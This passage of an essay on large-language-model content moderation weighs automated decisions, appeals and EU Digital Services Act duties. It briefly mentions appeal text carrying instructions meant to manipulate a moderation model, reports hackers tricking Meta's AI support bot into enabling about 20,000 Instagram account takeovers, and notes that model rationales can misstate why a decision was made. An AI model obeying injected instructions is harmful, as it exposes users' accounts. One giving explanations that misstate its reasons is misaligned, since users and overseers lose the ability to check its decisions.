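- the same rates for each language, and for dialects such as African American English and Maghrebi Arabic
- results for a random sample of decisions that no person reviewed, including reports that a model closed
- who supplied the correct answers, how often they agreed, and whether they could read the original language and the thread
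- which human reviewers it compared the models with, and how long they had for each post
- which model and which version of the policy it tested
- how many people appealed in each language, who decided their appeals, and how many they won

It would also help to report contested cases separately.

### Should models decide or only assist?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, accepts that automated moderation is permanent. York and McSherry (2026) argue in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that the question now is under what conditions companies should use it. In a second post, EFF recommends that companies use automation to help human moderators rather than replace them, and that they audit their systems regularly for bias, especially in low-resource languages and conflict zones. It also opposes laws that would in effect force platforms to automate.

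The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil liberties group, sees more promise in using models before and after a moderation decision than in having them make it. Marlena Wisniak, who wrote its report, told Hendrix (2025) in *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation* that models could suggest a rewording before someone posts, explain a removal or help a user appeal. She considered automated removal still too risky, especially during protests and crises, which are unusual events that training data represents poorly. Models have improved since then, but they still can't be trained on events that haven't happened yet. Wisniak also warned that when many platforms build on one model, they can all inherit its mistakes.

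Neumann and colleagues argue that prompts alone cannot govern a community. A platform's policy is only one layer of the instructions a model may receive, and the model's developer can give its own instructions priority. They also expect volunteer moderators who stop applying the rules themselves to lose expertise. A community might start rewording its rules to suit the model. Because a model can't take responsibility for a decision, they conclude that it should only assist people.

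The point about layers applies mainly to models that a company runs for its customers. A community that runs an open model such as gpt-oss-safeguard controls all the written instructions, but not what the model learned in training. The argument from responsibility is weaker. A keyword filter can't take responsibility either, but the company using it can, as long as someone there has to answer for the filter's decisions and has the power to reverse them.

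Neumann and colleagues predict the loss of expertise but don't test it. Meta's case suggests how it could happen, because its models learn from human decisions. If people make only a tenth of those decisions, Meta will have far fewer recent examples for teaching the models new slang. Most of those examples will also be unusual cases, because the models will handle the ordinary ones.

Supporters of LLM moderation can reply that human review was never very good. Facebook's moderators couldn't agree on which rule the "two buttons" meme broke, and contract moderators have heavy daily quotas. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025) acknowledges that human review is costly, hard to expand and often psychologically harmful. York and McSherry say the main benefit of automation is that it spares people this work, though they point out that the people who label training data face similar material.

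If a model judges videos of graphic violence as accurately as contractors do, using it is a clear improvement because fewer people have to watch the videos. This is a good argument against requiring a person to make every first decision.

It is a weaker argument for automating appeals. If two reviewers each make the wrong decision on 10% of posts, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1% of posts. A model that judges the same post twice will usually repeat its error. Human errors aren't fully independent either, since the reviewer who upheld the removal of the Himba photo applied the same defective rule as the classifier. But two people are more likely to notice different things than two runs of one model.

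Automated errors can also affect a huge number of users at once. Meta said that a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives on its services.

### What an appeal can correct

An appeal works best when the first decision lacked information. The user who wrote the post can explain that a slur is reclaimed or that a quotation comes from a news report, and EFF wants every platform to let users add this kind of context. If the model misread the post, a different reader might get it right. An appeal is less likely to help when the rule is defective, because another reviewer applying the same rule will probably confirm the removal. The platform needs a way to send such cases to the people who write the policy. An appeal can settle a contested case, but not everyone will accept the result.

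EFF wants human moderators to decide all appeals. Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, also opposes letting models decide them, because an automated appeal against an automated decision could become a self-perpetuating loop. She would allow models to sort appeals, for example by urgency. But if a model is wrongly confident that a removal was right, it may put the appeal at the bottom of a long queue, and the person appealing may wait for weeks.

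An automated appeal would be less likely to repeat the first decision if the author could add new information. But the author could also lie or include instructions meant to manipulate the model. In a related case, Hutchinson reports that hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot and broke into about 20,000 Instagram accounts.

At Meta, people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, according to the company's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*. In its March announcement, Meta promised better ways to appeal against mistakes but did not say that a person would decide appeals about individual posts.

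Appeals are more complicated when a platform uses another company's model. Wisniak asks whether the platform or the model's developer is responsible for fixing an error. The platform can restore a post and edit its policy, but it may depend on the developer to correct a bias from training.

### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

In the European Union, platforms can't settle these questions entirely for themselves. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes or restricts a post to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement has to include:

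- the facts and circumstances the platform relied on
- the law or policy term it applied, and why the post falls under it
- whether it used automated means to find the post or make the decision
- how the user can challenge the decision

Article 20 requires platforms, except small companies, to offer a free complaints process for at least six months after a decision. People whose reports the platform rejected can use it too. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not rely solely on automation to make them. Under Article 21, users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions don't bind the platform.

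In the EU, a model can therefore sort complaints and draft replies, but it can't decide complaints alone. The Act doesn't specify how closely staff must review each case, so an employee who approves a hundred drafted rejections an hour might satisfy the wording of Article 20 while defeating its purpose.

Model-written rationales can meet much of Article 17, and they may be more useful than the stock notices users often receive. Wisniak suggests that a model could point to the exact moments in an hour-long video that may break a rule. But she warns that a model's explanation can misrepresent its decision or the policy. Such an explanation may fall short of Article 17 even if it sounds plausible, because the article requires platforms to give the facts they relied on.

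Suppose the forum's model removes the bus post and its rationale is that the writer endorsed the insult. The model might actually have removed it because the word "sewer" appeared next to a nationality. The rationale would then be clear and specific, but wrong about both the post and why it was removed. The writer could still use it to appeal, by pointing out that the post reports what a stranger said, and a human reviewer could check that.

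People can disagree about how strictly to read Article 17. On a looser reading, it may be enough for the platform to give accurate reasons that justify the removal and take responsibility for them, since human reviewers can't always say what led them to a decision either. On a stricter reading, the stated reasons must be the ones that produced the decision, which a rationale alone can't prove. A platform could gather some evidence with researchers' deletion test, by removing the cited rule or changing the cited fact to see whether the verdict changes.

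The Act also addresses part of the dispute over Meta's averages. Article 42 requires very large platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. Meta already issues transparency reports for Facebook under the Act (Meta, 2025). The requirement covers Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but not Swahili or Tamil, which have far more.
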